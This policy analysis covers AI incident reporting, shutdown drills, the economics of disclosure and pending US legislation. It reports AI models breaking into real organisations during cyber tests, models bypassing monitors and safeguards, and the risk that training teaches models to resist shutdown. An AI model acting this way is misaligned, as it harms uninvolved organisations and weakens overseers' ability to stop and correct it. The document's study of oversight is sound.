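Live tests can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent, as they did at Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked. According to The Vanguard USA, the federal agencies advise using AI systems to attack a developer's controls only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

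The testers can drill the staff's response with the scripted program instead of a model that can hack. The program could contact a server the testers own, which would trigger the same alert without affecting anyone else. The developer and the testers should each check the network connections before starting, and the control group should be able to end the drill at once. Trials with powerful models would be riskier, and a developer should not begin them until it has shown that its shutdown works on something harmless.

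Drills during training may also teach a model to resist shutdown, if the training process rewards it for completing its task despite an attempt to stop it. Under the federal guidance, developers should recover from training incidents without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. They would need to take the same care with drills, for example by excluding the results from training.

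There is also no agreed definition of failure. One developer might call a drill successful because its monitor raised an alert, while another might do so only if its staff stopped every agent. Even two developers that both used impact tolerances might choose very different limits. The FedScoop article proposes that participants agree on what success means before an exercise begins, and state afterwards which systems they did not test.

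Regulators could start with requirements that don't depend on an agreed level of harm. They could ask whether the automatic shutdown worked, whether someone on duty had the authority to use it, and whether a warning reached the right person at an affected organisation. Developers could set their own time limits at first, as British banks do, and explain them to a supervisor. Some would choose easy limits, but a supervisor who saw results from several companies could challenge them.

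Resilience testing is least useful once a model's weights are public, because a developer can shut down its own servers but cannot recall copies from other people's computers. Ya Libnan reported that a hacker allegedly used AI tools, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers in a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, and a shutdown drill would not prepare the company to stop anyone who had already downloaded them.

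For open-weight models, the most useful tests would come before release, while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. After release, a drill could measure how quickly the developer warns organisations at risk from a new danger, and whether they can defend themselves. A drill for weight theft should test whether staff can interrupt the copying, since shutting down the original model would not affect a stolen copy.

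Changes to computer chips might eventually make some copies of an AI model easier to stop. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid authorisation, Axios reports. Engineers would have to make existing versions of the technology harder to get round, and countries would have to agree to build it into all of the most advanced AI chips. Even then, a model small enough for older chips could keep running without authorisation.

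## How competition affects what AI firms disclose

A drill can show how quickly a developer can warn people outside the company. After a real incident, the developer also has to decide whether to warn anyone. Where the law leaves that decision to the developer, it may depend on how rivals, customers and investors would react.

### Why silence should look suspicious

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies will disclose even unflattering facts, because buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding something worse. Suppose five developers have had zero, one, two, three and four serious incidents, and each loses $10 million in business for every incident that customers know about or assume. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average of two, so silence costs each developer $20 million. The developers with zero and one do better by publishing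 their records. The remaining three average three incidents, so the developer with two now gains by publishing. That leaves an average of 3.5, so the developer with three publishes as well. Only the developer with four stays silent, and customers can infer that it has the worst record.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it depends on sceptical customers. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has a low lifetime cost. A careful buyer would wonder what the salesman left out. Disclosures must also be truthful, perhaps because an auditor checks them (Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*). Disclosure must cost nothing, and customers must know that the company has something to disclose. AI incidents often meet neither of these last two conditions.

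Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure can stop the unravelling partway. For example, rivals might learn from an incident report how a developer's monitoring works. If that costs each of the five developers $12 million, the one with no incidents still publishes, because staying silent would cost it $20 million. The developer with one incident would then lose $22 million by publishing and $25 million by staying silent, so it publishes too. But the developer with two would lose $32 million by publishing and only $30 million by staying silent, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell it apart from the developer with four.

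Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold news that would not affect their company's future earnings. Dye answered that investors cannot be sure the managers have any news. Suppose 20 developers are silent. Two found break-ins and hid them, three had break-ins they never noticed, and 15 had none. Customers who assumed all 20 were hiding break-ins would be wrong about 18, so the two can stay silent without being identified.

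This explanation fits AI incidents well. Anthropic had nothing to disclose about its April break-in until it searched its records in July. Irregular, which ran the tests, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that such events happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A developer could easily miss them and would struggle to prove that it had none.

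### What it costs to report

Suppose, for illustration, that reporting an incident costs a developer $40 million in lost customers, legal fees and staff time. If the developer stays silent, it pays nothing unless outsiders discover the incident, in which case it pays the same $40 million plus a $1 million fine. If the chance of discovery is p, silence costs 41p million dollars on average, so it is cheaper than reporting whenever p is below 40/41, or about 98%.

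At a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $360 million before reporting became cheaper, because a 10% chance of losing $400 million is an expected loss of $40 million. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would reach $360 million for a developer with $12 billion in turnover.

Other changes to the example can matter as much as the fine:

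| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Cost if outsiders discover the incident | Silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $41 million | 98% |
| $3 million fine, New York's limit for later violations | $40 million | $43 million | 93% |
| Concealment doubles the loss of business and other costs | $40 million | $81 million | 49% |
| $360 million fine | $40 million | $400 million | 10% |
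| The report stays confidential and costs only $2 million | $2 million | $41 million | 5% |

In this example, confidentiality therefore encourages reporting more than even the very large fine does. But it also prevents customers and other possible victims from seeing the report. And firms face no fine for staying silent about an incident the law does not cover, as was probably the case with the Hugging Face breach under California's law.

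The developer can also avoid choosing whether to report by not looking for incidents. Suppose a search of old transcripts costs $5 million and has a 30% chance of finding an incident. Suppose also that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering any incident, and that the developer faces no fine for failing to report one it did not know about. On average, a developer that searches and reports what it finds pays $17 million, while one that never searches pays $1.2 million.

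This leaves out the main benefit of searching, which is that the developer can repair the fault. If an unrepaired fault has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, not searching costs $31.2 million on average, so searching and reporting is the better choice. But a developer that searches, repairs the fault and tells nobody pays only about $6.2 million, so even a company that takes safety seriously can have a financial reason not to report it.

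Badly designed laws can add to the problem. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only after it assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to assess less carefully or not at all. California's rule that companies must send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use has some of this weakness. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company does not suffer for having found a problem.

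### What hacked companies kept quiet

Companies have faced similar choices about cyberattacks for much longer. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, but by only 0.7% for a disclosed attack. Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. They also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

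Investors may also have punished the concealment itself, and that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the attacks being more severe. The comparison leaves out attacks that nobody outside the firm discovered, so it cannot show how often concealment works.

Later research on American laws that require companies to notify people about data breaches has produced mixed results. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (Ashraf and Sunder, 2023) found that shareholders' risk fell after states passed such laws, which suggests that managers did more to prevent breaches. *The Unintended Cost of Data Breach Notification Laws* (Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg, 2024) found signs that managers hoarded more bad news. Both could be true, because a law may lead a company to improve its defences and also make it more guarded about whatever still goes wrong.

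Reports that go only to an authority avoid some of the damage to a company's reputation, but setting the penalty for not reporting can be difficult. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator audits companies and fines those with unreported breaches. The audit can uncover a breach, but it cannot show whether the company hid the breach or never noticed it. A heavy fine therefore also falls on companies that were unaware, while a light one does little to deter concealment. Even with optimistic assumptions about how much the reports reduce losses, it may be hard to set a fine at which the law does more good than harm.

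An auditor might do better at an AI developer than in the model, because logs can show who opened an alert and what they did next. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert of June 27, so an auditor with access to those records could have disproved a claim that nobody had seen it. If a developer kept no such logs, the auditor would have the same problem as in the model.

### One testing company and four developers

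Irregular's tests allow a rare comparison, because four competing developers learned of similar break-ins at about the same time. In September 2026, Irregular said that the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all part of one issue and that it had told the developers in late July (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes the separate announcements that followed.

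The developers' own accounts support most of this story, but Anthropic found its cases itself and then told Irregular. OpenAI did learn of its cases from Irregular, according to its post on third-party cyber evaluations (OpenAI, 2026).

| Developer | How it learned | When the public learned | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found its cases on July 24; told Irregular on July 27 | July 30 | 6 days |
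| OpenAI | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 | 6 days |
| Meta | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | August 5 or 6 | Roughly a week |
| Google | From Irregular at the end of July | September 18 | About 7 weeks |

It is unclear whether Meta made its disclosure before or after journalists had the story. A letter from the Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) refers to a disclosure dated August 5, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that The Information first reported the story on August 6 and that Meta then confirmed it.

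Google did not publicly disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies in May until the Wall Street Journal contacted it, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google confirmed the break-ins four months after they happened. It had known about them for the last seven weeks of that time and chose not to disclose them. Google said the incidents did not require public disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. It compared them to a "bug bounty", in which researchers look for flaws and report them to the owner. The comparison is weak because the three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws, as a company offering a bug bounty does.

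Google said it had notified the three companies and federal authorities, so counting only public announcements would understate how open it was with the people who most needed to know.

The sequence gives the unravelling theory mixed support. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led a rival, Anthropic, to discover and publish more. But Google said nothing publicly for more than six weeks after three rivals described break-ins at the same testing company. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had anything to disclose, and Irregular declined to say whether there were cases beyond the first three, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

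In mid-August, Irregular published its own account, saying it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Irregular also wrote that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. It has not explained the difference between these two statements.

Irregular also argued that the cases were not "materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. Anthropic's account, in which each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, supports Woodward. How incidents are counted affects how many reports a law would require and how bad a company's record looks.

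An evaluator in Irregular's position may know more about an industry-wide fault than any one developer, but it depends on those developers for work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies, and potential conflicts of interest. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, which does not have developers as customers, disclosed how many incidents it had, when they happened and which models were involved. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests a partial remedy, in which contracts would let a client find out months later whether its tests had run in a faulty environment. The public would still depend on the client to disclose the fault.

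### Pressures towards silence

OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and other safeguards, according to an Axios report cited in Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Most of the incidents were not public, and none of the unpublished ones was known to have caused tangible harm. Many may be too trivial to publish, but outsiders cannot check how the companies chose which to disclose.

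Bad news costs a company more when it is planning a share offering. Anthropic is preparing to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to press reports cited in an opinion article on Common Dreams. At that valuation, a 1% fall would be worth $20 billion, or 20,000 times California's maximum fine for a violation. According to the article, Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable, which gives the company a strong incentive not to pause. That incentive could also make an incident report unwelcome if it might lead to a pause.

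However, investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus. Anthropic's draft reportedly warns that its models could resist shutdown or conceal information, but investors cannot tell from such a warning how often models have done either. Anthropic also disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip on October 9, less than three weeks before the late-October filing noted in Hoefer's article. The planned offering did not prevent that disclosure, though it may have affected others.

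A stock market listing does not guarantee openness. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) observe in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, disclosed less about their finances and operations than listed companies do. They propose adding AI incidents, such as systemic model failures and major changes to safeguards, to the events that listed companies must promptly report to investors. Yet Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already listed when Google took seven weeks to confirm its break-ins. Alphabet's shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading when the news came out. This gives no sign that investors punished the delay, although a few hours of trading in a company with many other businesses is poor evidence about the cost of disclosure.

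Disclosures can also attract legal trouble. Hoefer warns that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The Washington Post (2026) reported that in August the Republican attorneys general of 15 states warned OpenAI that its systems' break-ins at other companies might have been illegal, and told it to preserve its records of them. Senator Blunt Rochester questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and later Meta, about their security. Google had not yet disclosed a case that she could ask about.

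The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

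Nothing public shows that the inquiry punished these two companies for their openness, though other developers might conclude that it is safer to publish less. Staying silent also carries a legal risk. The commission examines deceptive practices, and a company that advertised its safeguards while hiding their failures could give the commission a stronger case against it.

### Pressures towards candour

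A developer has less to gain from silence when someone else is likely to publish. Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The UK institute told OpenAI on August 3 about unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. OpenAI described them the next day, in the same post as the Irregular case, and linked to the institute's report. The pressure to disclose is much weaker when victims notice nothing, as with the two organisations that Anthropic first reached in July. Journalists can report some of these incidents, but only after someone has told them.

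Customers' reactions could encourage or discourage disclosure. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that security was becoming more important when companies chose suppliers. Disclosing incidents might help a developer with buyers who ask for a full incident history, but it would hurt the developer with buyers who avoid any company in the news. Moorhead's comment does not show which kind of buyer is more common.

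A company that publishes first can at least choose how to describe the event. In its July report, Anthropic praised OpenAI for disclosing the Hugging Face breach, then contrasted that breach with its own incidents. It said that it had found them through its own review, that its models had used an open path to the internet rather than a new software flaw, and that its most recent model had stopped when it recognised a real target. Google likewise said that Gemini had "acted appropriately". These details are relevant, but they are also the ones each company would want customers to notice. The careful furnace buyer in Milgrom's example would also ask about what was left out, such as how long the activity went undetected.

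Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis have backed calls for agreed standards for reporting such incidents, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*. Hassabis took this position before the public knew about Google's own cases. A company can support a rule for everyone and still decline to go first, because a shared rule removes much of the disadvantage of reporting.

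Suppose $30 million of the $40 million cost of reporting in the earlier example comes from customers who leave for rivals that seem safer. If those rivals had to report similar incidents, the customers would have less reason to leave, and reporting might cost only $10 million. A developer caught hiding an incident could still lose $41 million. Silence would then be cheaper than reporting only if the chance of discovery were below about 24%, instead of 98%.

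The Business Times reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia have opposed new regulation, arguing that companies should be capable of regulating themselves. Some smaller AI companies fear that more rules would make it harder to compete with larger rivals. A report that costs the same for every company would take a larger share of a small company's budget, even though it may have fewer incidents to report.

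## The case for compulsion and the objections

Commercial pressure to stay silent is one reason to make incident reports compulsory, but it does not settle the matter. The full argument for mandatory reporting and resilience testing has four premises:

- People outside the frontier developers need to know about serious incidents, and need evidence that developers could control the next one.
- Developers will not supply enough of this voluntarily.
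- A legal duty would make them supply it.
- The cost is acceptable.

### Who would use the reports

Sceptics can point out that governments have handled warnings badly. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat in a government mailbox for almost 36 hours. Cal OES also cannot demand a developer's logs. The incidents of 2026 did limited harm, so legislators who act now may write rules for the wrong danger. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks.

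They favour laws that generate evidence for later decisions, and see SB 53 as an example. A reporting duty suits that purpose because it leaves developers free to decide how to build their models. Warnings are also useful outside government, because they let victims replace stolen passwords and other developers close the same gap in their sandboxes. The slow record of agencies is therefore a good reason to give them staff and powers, and to require developers to notify victims directly, but not to abandon mandatory reporting.

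A developer that reports no incidents may be well defended, lucky or inattentive, and a surprise drill can help show which. But nobody has yet shown that drills prevent AI incidents, so the evidence for compulsory drills is weaker than the evidence for compulsory reporting. The evidence best supports simple requirements, such as making developers prove that an automatic shutdown works.

### What companies have promised

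The best evidence that a mandate is unnecessary is that developers disclosed most of the well-documented incidents of 2026, generally without being legally required to. Most large developers have also signed voluntary agreements.

The most prominent is the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the results. Under the accord, companies should also ensure their models do not hack other systems. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some signatories were already doing some of this.

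The White House's voluntary AI accord mainly gives assurance to a company's own directors. It has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but they cannot police rivals whose records they cannot see. The first milestones fall on December 31, so it is too early to judge the accord by its results. The signatories accept in its text that Congress might eventually turn the steps into law.

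An older pledge shows how little such promises may guarantee. In 2023, Google and six other companies voluntarily promised the White House, among other things, to share information about risks and vulnerabilities, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Google told the affected companies and federal authorities about Gemini's break-ins but did not at first tell the public. It may still have kept its promise, since sharing information does not necessarily mean publishing it.

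The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members warn one another, but it gives governments and victims no right to the same warnings. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, goes further by promising shared alerts about serious incidents. It also promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, xAI is not in the Forum, and Microsoft did not sign the White House accord. Of the large developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all three.

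Federal officials also test some models by agreement. In May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August, large AI companies accepted a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would know the details. These reviews may inform officials, but outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

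Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Industry money need not make such a body weak. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is funded by fees from the American stockbrokers it oversees, but federal law requires most of them to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI body without compulsory membership or a public supervisor would depend on the goodwill of the companies it judged. It could still write useful definitions and test methods, which legislators could later adopt.

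### Whether lawsuits are enough

Another view is that existing liability law gives developers enough reason to behave well. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force has pointed to product liability and corporate responsibility laws. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to prevent it. A court can also order the developer to hand over its logs, and liability law does not require legislators to define every kind of AI incident in advance.

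But a victim can sue only if it knows that something happened and who was responsible. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. A near miss has no victim, and small losses may not justify a lawsuit. If an agent breaks into 1,000 organisations and each spends $5,000 on cleanup, the total harm is $5 million, but none of them would spend $100,000 on a lawsuit to recover $5,000. They might sue together, but only if they learned that the same agent had broken into all of them.

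It is also unsettled how far a developer is responsible for what an agent does without being instructed to. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Rep. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Their sponsors evidently do not want to rely on existing law alone.

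Liability and reporting can work together. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing AI's risks requires both strong liability and regulation. If developers had to notify victims, more victims would be able to sue. This would make liability a stronger incentive but also give developers another reason to say as little as possible.

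### Making a duty work

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, which California officials said did not meet SB 53's narrower threshold. This suggests that a reporting duty can produce reports if its wording covers the event, but one case is weak evidence, and OpenAI had voluntarily signed the EU's Code of Practice.

Developers may not comply with even a well-worded law. Legislators have four main ways to encourage compliance, and the table compares these in SB 53 and in the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

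| Method | Effect on a developer | Main weakness | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Silence costs more if discovered | Little effect if discovery is unlikely | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, for all frontier developers |
| Safe harbour | A candid report costs less | May excuse carelessness | None for incident reports | None for incident reports |
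| Whistleblower protection | Silence is more likely to be discovered | Employers may guess who spoke | Covers staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
| Confidentiality | A report does less commercial damage | Other possible victims may not learn of the danger | Exempts reports from the public records law | Limits access to officials who need the information |

Daily penalties can grow large. Suppose again that reporting an incident would cost a developer $40 million in lost business and other expenses. If outsiders discovered the incident 100 days after the report was due, the developer would lose the same $40 million and could owe another $100 million under the FRONTIER Act. With a 10% chance of discovery, silence would cost $14 million on average, still less than reporting. With a 30% chance, it would cost $42 million, more than reporting.

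Whistleblowers could make a difference, and SB 53 protects some of them. It bars retaliation against covered employees who tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer outside the covered teams would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking but may not help someone who reports a danger when no rule has been broken.

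Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act, included protections for employees. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, left them out. Employees, like other members of the public, could still submit confidential reports to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the bill would not stop an employer from firing them for doing so. That protection would have to come from a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

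The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements covers the reports that developers publish about new models, but not their incident reports. Other federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to federal officials about something material, so a developer that invented an account would risk prosecution. But it could still file an accurate report that left out embarrassing facts the form did not request.

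### Candid reports in court

A candid report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer warns. A report on the Hugging Face breach, for example, might explain that on-call staff had seen a warning on June 27 and let the test continue. Investigators could use that sentence to improve the rules for stopping a test, but a cautious lawyer would delete it.

SB 53 makes incident reports confidential but does not bar their use as evidence in a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act has no such bar either, and it would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers for violating its reporting rules. Because attorneys general also enforce many other state laws, a developer would have reason to treat each report as a statement to a possible opponent. By contrast, the bill would shield the independent organisations that assess the largest developers from most lawsuits over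 a catastrophe.

Congress chose a different balance for cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, plaintiffs cannot use a company's mandatory report, or any document created solely to prepare it, as evidence. They can still seek the original logs and emails. Companies can therefore report candidly without hiding the underlying facts from a court.

A similar rule for AI would need a duty to preserve logs. Otherwise, a developer could put the damaging facts in a protected report and let the original records expire. The rule should also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, as aviation's protection for pilots does. GovAI recommends a trial of such protection, which is sensible because nobody knows how much protection would make AI companies more candid. The trial could compare how complete their reports are with and without it.

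### What the duty would cost

A threshold of 10^26 operations excludes most small companies. Training a model at that threshold takes about 28 million chip-hours at 10^15 operations a second, which would cost $56 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. If an incident report took 100 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, it would cost $20,000, less than 0.05% of the cost of the training run. A drill that idled 10,000 chips for an hour would cost another $20,000 in lost computing time.

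Lawyers, monitoring systems and yearly audits would cost much more. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires more of larger developers. Every frontier developer would report incidents, but only those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit. Continuous outside assessment would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

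The bill would let officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. That protects smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. But officials could not extend the rules to a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computation.

The largest published estimate of regulatory cost comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, which calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate provides little evidence about the cost of incident reporting because it covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier incidents.

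Exposing trade secrets is a more serious concern, and exposing dangerous technical details is more serious still. A government database of unrepaired sandbox flaws would be a valuable target for hackers. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to protect incident reports, but its explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers only material from the independent assessments. Officials might still withhold an incident report under FOIA's existing exemption for confidential business information.

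A safer approach would be for developers to send the agency a short notice and keep the working details of an attack at the company, where officials could inspect them. The bill already lets developers require auditors to review sensitive material on site, and lets them restrict the notes auditors take. For incidents, the agency would also need the right to take copies of evidence that might disappear.

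Critics of regulation also worry that large companies will shape the rules to exclude rivals. Washington has given them some reason to be suspicious. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs objected to the secrecy of the August review framework. That secrecy makes it hard for a startup to prepare for a test whose rules only its competitors know.

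Licences and expensive audits carry the greatest risk of protecting incumbents, because they can keep new companies out of the market. A reporting duty gives incumbents less of an advantage, because the companies that run the most agents will probably have the most incidents to report. But large companies could use their influence, including through the Frontier Model Forum, to make the duty too narrow. Publishing draft rules and inviting comments from smaller developers, victims and researchers would reduce both risks.

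### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A federal ceiling prevents states from requiring more than federal law does, while a federal floor lets them set stricter rules but not weaker ones.

If Congress required reports within 72 hours and California later required reports of near misses within 24 hours, a federal ceiling would preempt the California law, but a federal floor would leave it in force. Either way, the federal deadline would replace California's present 15-day deadline.

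The FRONTIER Act as introduced is a ceiling that would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that states could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, and protect minors. The bill may also override state laws already in force, despite the word "new". Trahan's office said the June draft would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

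Supporters of a ceiling want one set of rules. Rep. Erin Houchin warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued in a December 1 debate that inconsistent laws cost smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state.

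The patchwork of state incident-reporting laws is still small. Three states define an incident in nearly the same way, and a developer that reports within 72 hours meets all their ordinary deadlines. The burden would grow if more states wrote their own definitions, so a common form and a single portal would help even if state laws stayed in force.

Opponents of a ceiling worry that Congress will be too slow to update it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said in the same debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was criticising a three-year limit on state laws, which was part of the June draft according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date, and it does not say that states would regain their powers if a court struck down the federal duties.

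Fiefia's bill would have required incident reports within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. It failed in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, overriding only state laws that are less protective. It may be difficult to decide which laws those are. SB 53, for example, gives developers more time to report than the FRONTIER Act would, but it also protects whistleblowers. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision, and the second method would let California keep its whistleblower protections while adopting the faster federal deadline. Trahan had not released the bill's full text by late November, so it is unclear which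 method she intends.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### The bills after the midterm elections

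No federal bill requiring frontier developers to report incidents had become law by early December 2026. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3 will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

| Bill | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In two House committees; its authors disagree about the revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee; Rep. Ted Lieu wants it passed before January |
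| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in June; its sponsor, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In a House committee since May 2025, with no committee vote |

Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. The elections have since given Democrats control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast.

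A Democratic majority makes a floor more likely to pass the House, but Democrats could not enact one alone. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

President Trump's position is hard to predict. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He might accept a narrow reporting law with Republican sponsors, but he would be less likely to accept a bill that also preserved stricter state laws.

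Britain plans to propose an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. If many countries adopted similar rules, developers would have less reason to fear that reporting would help foreign rivals.

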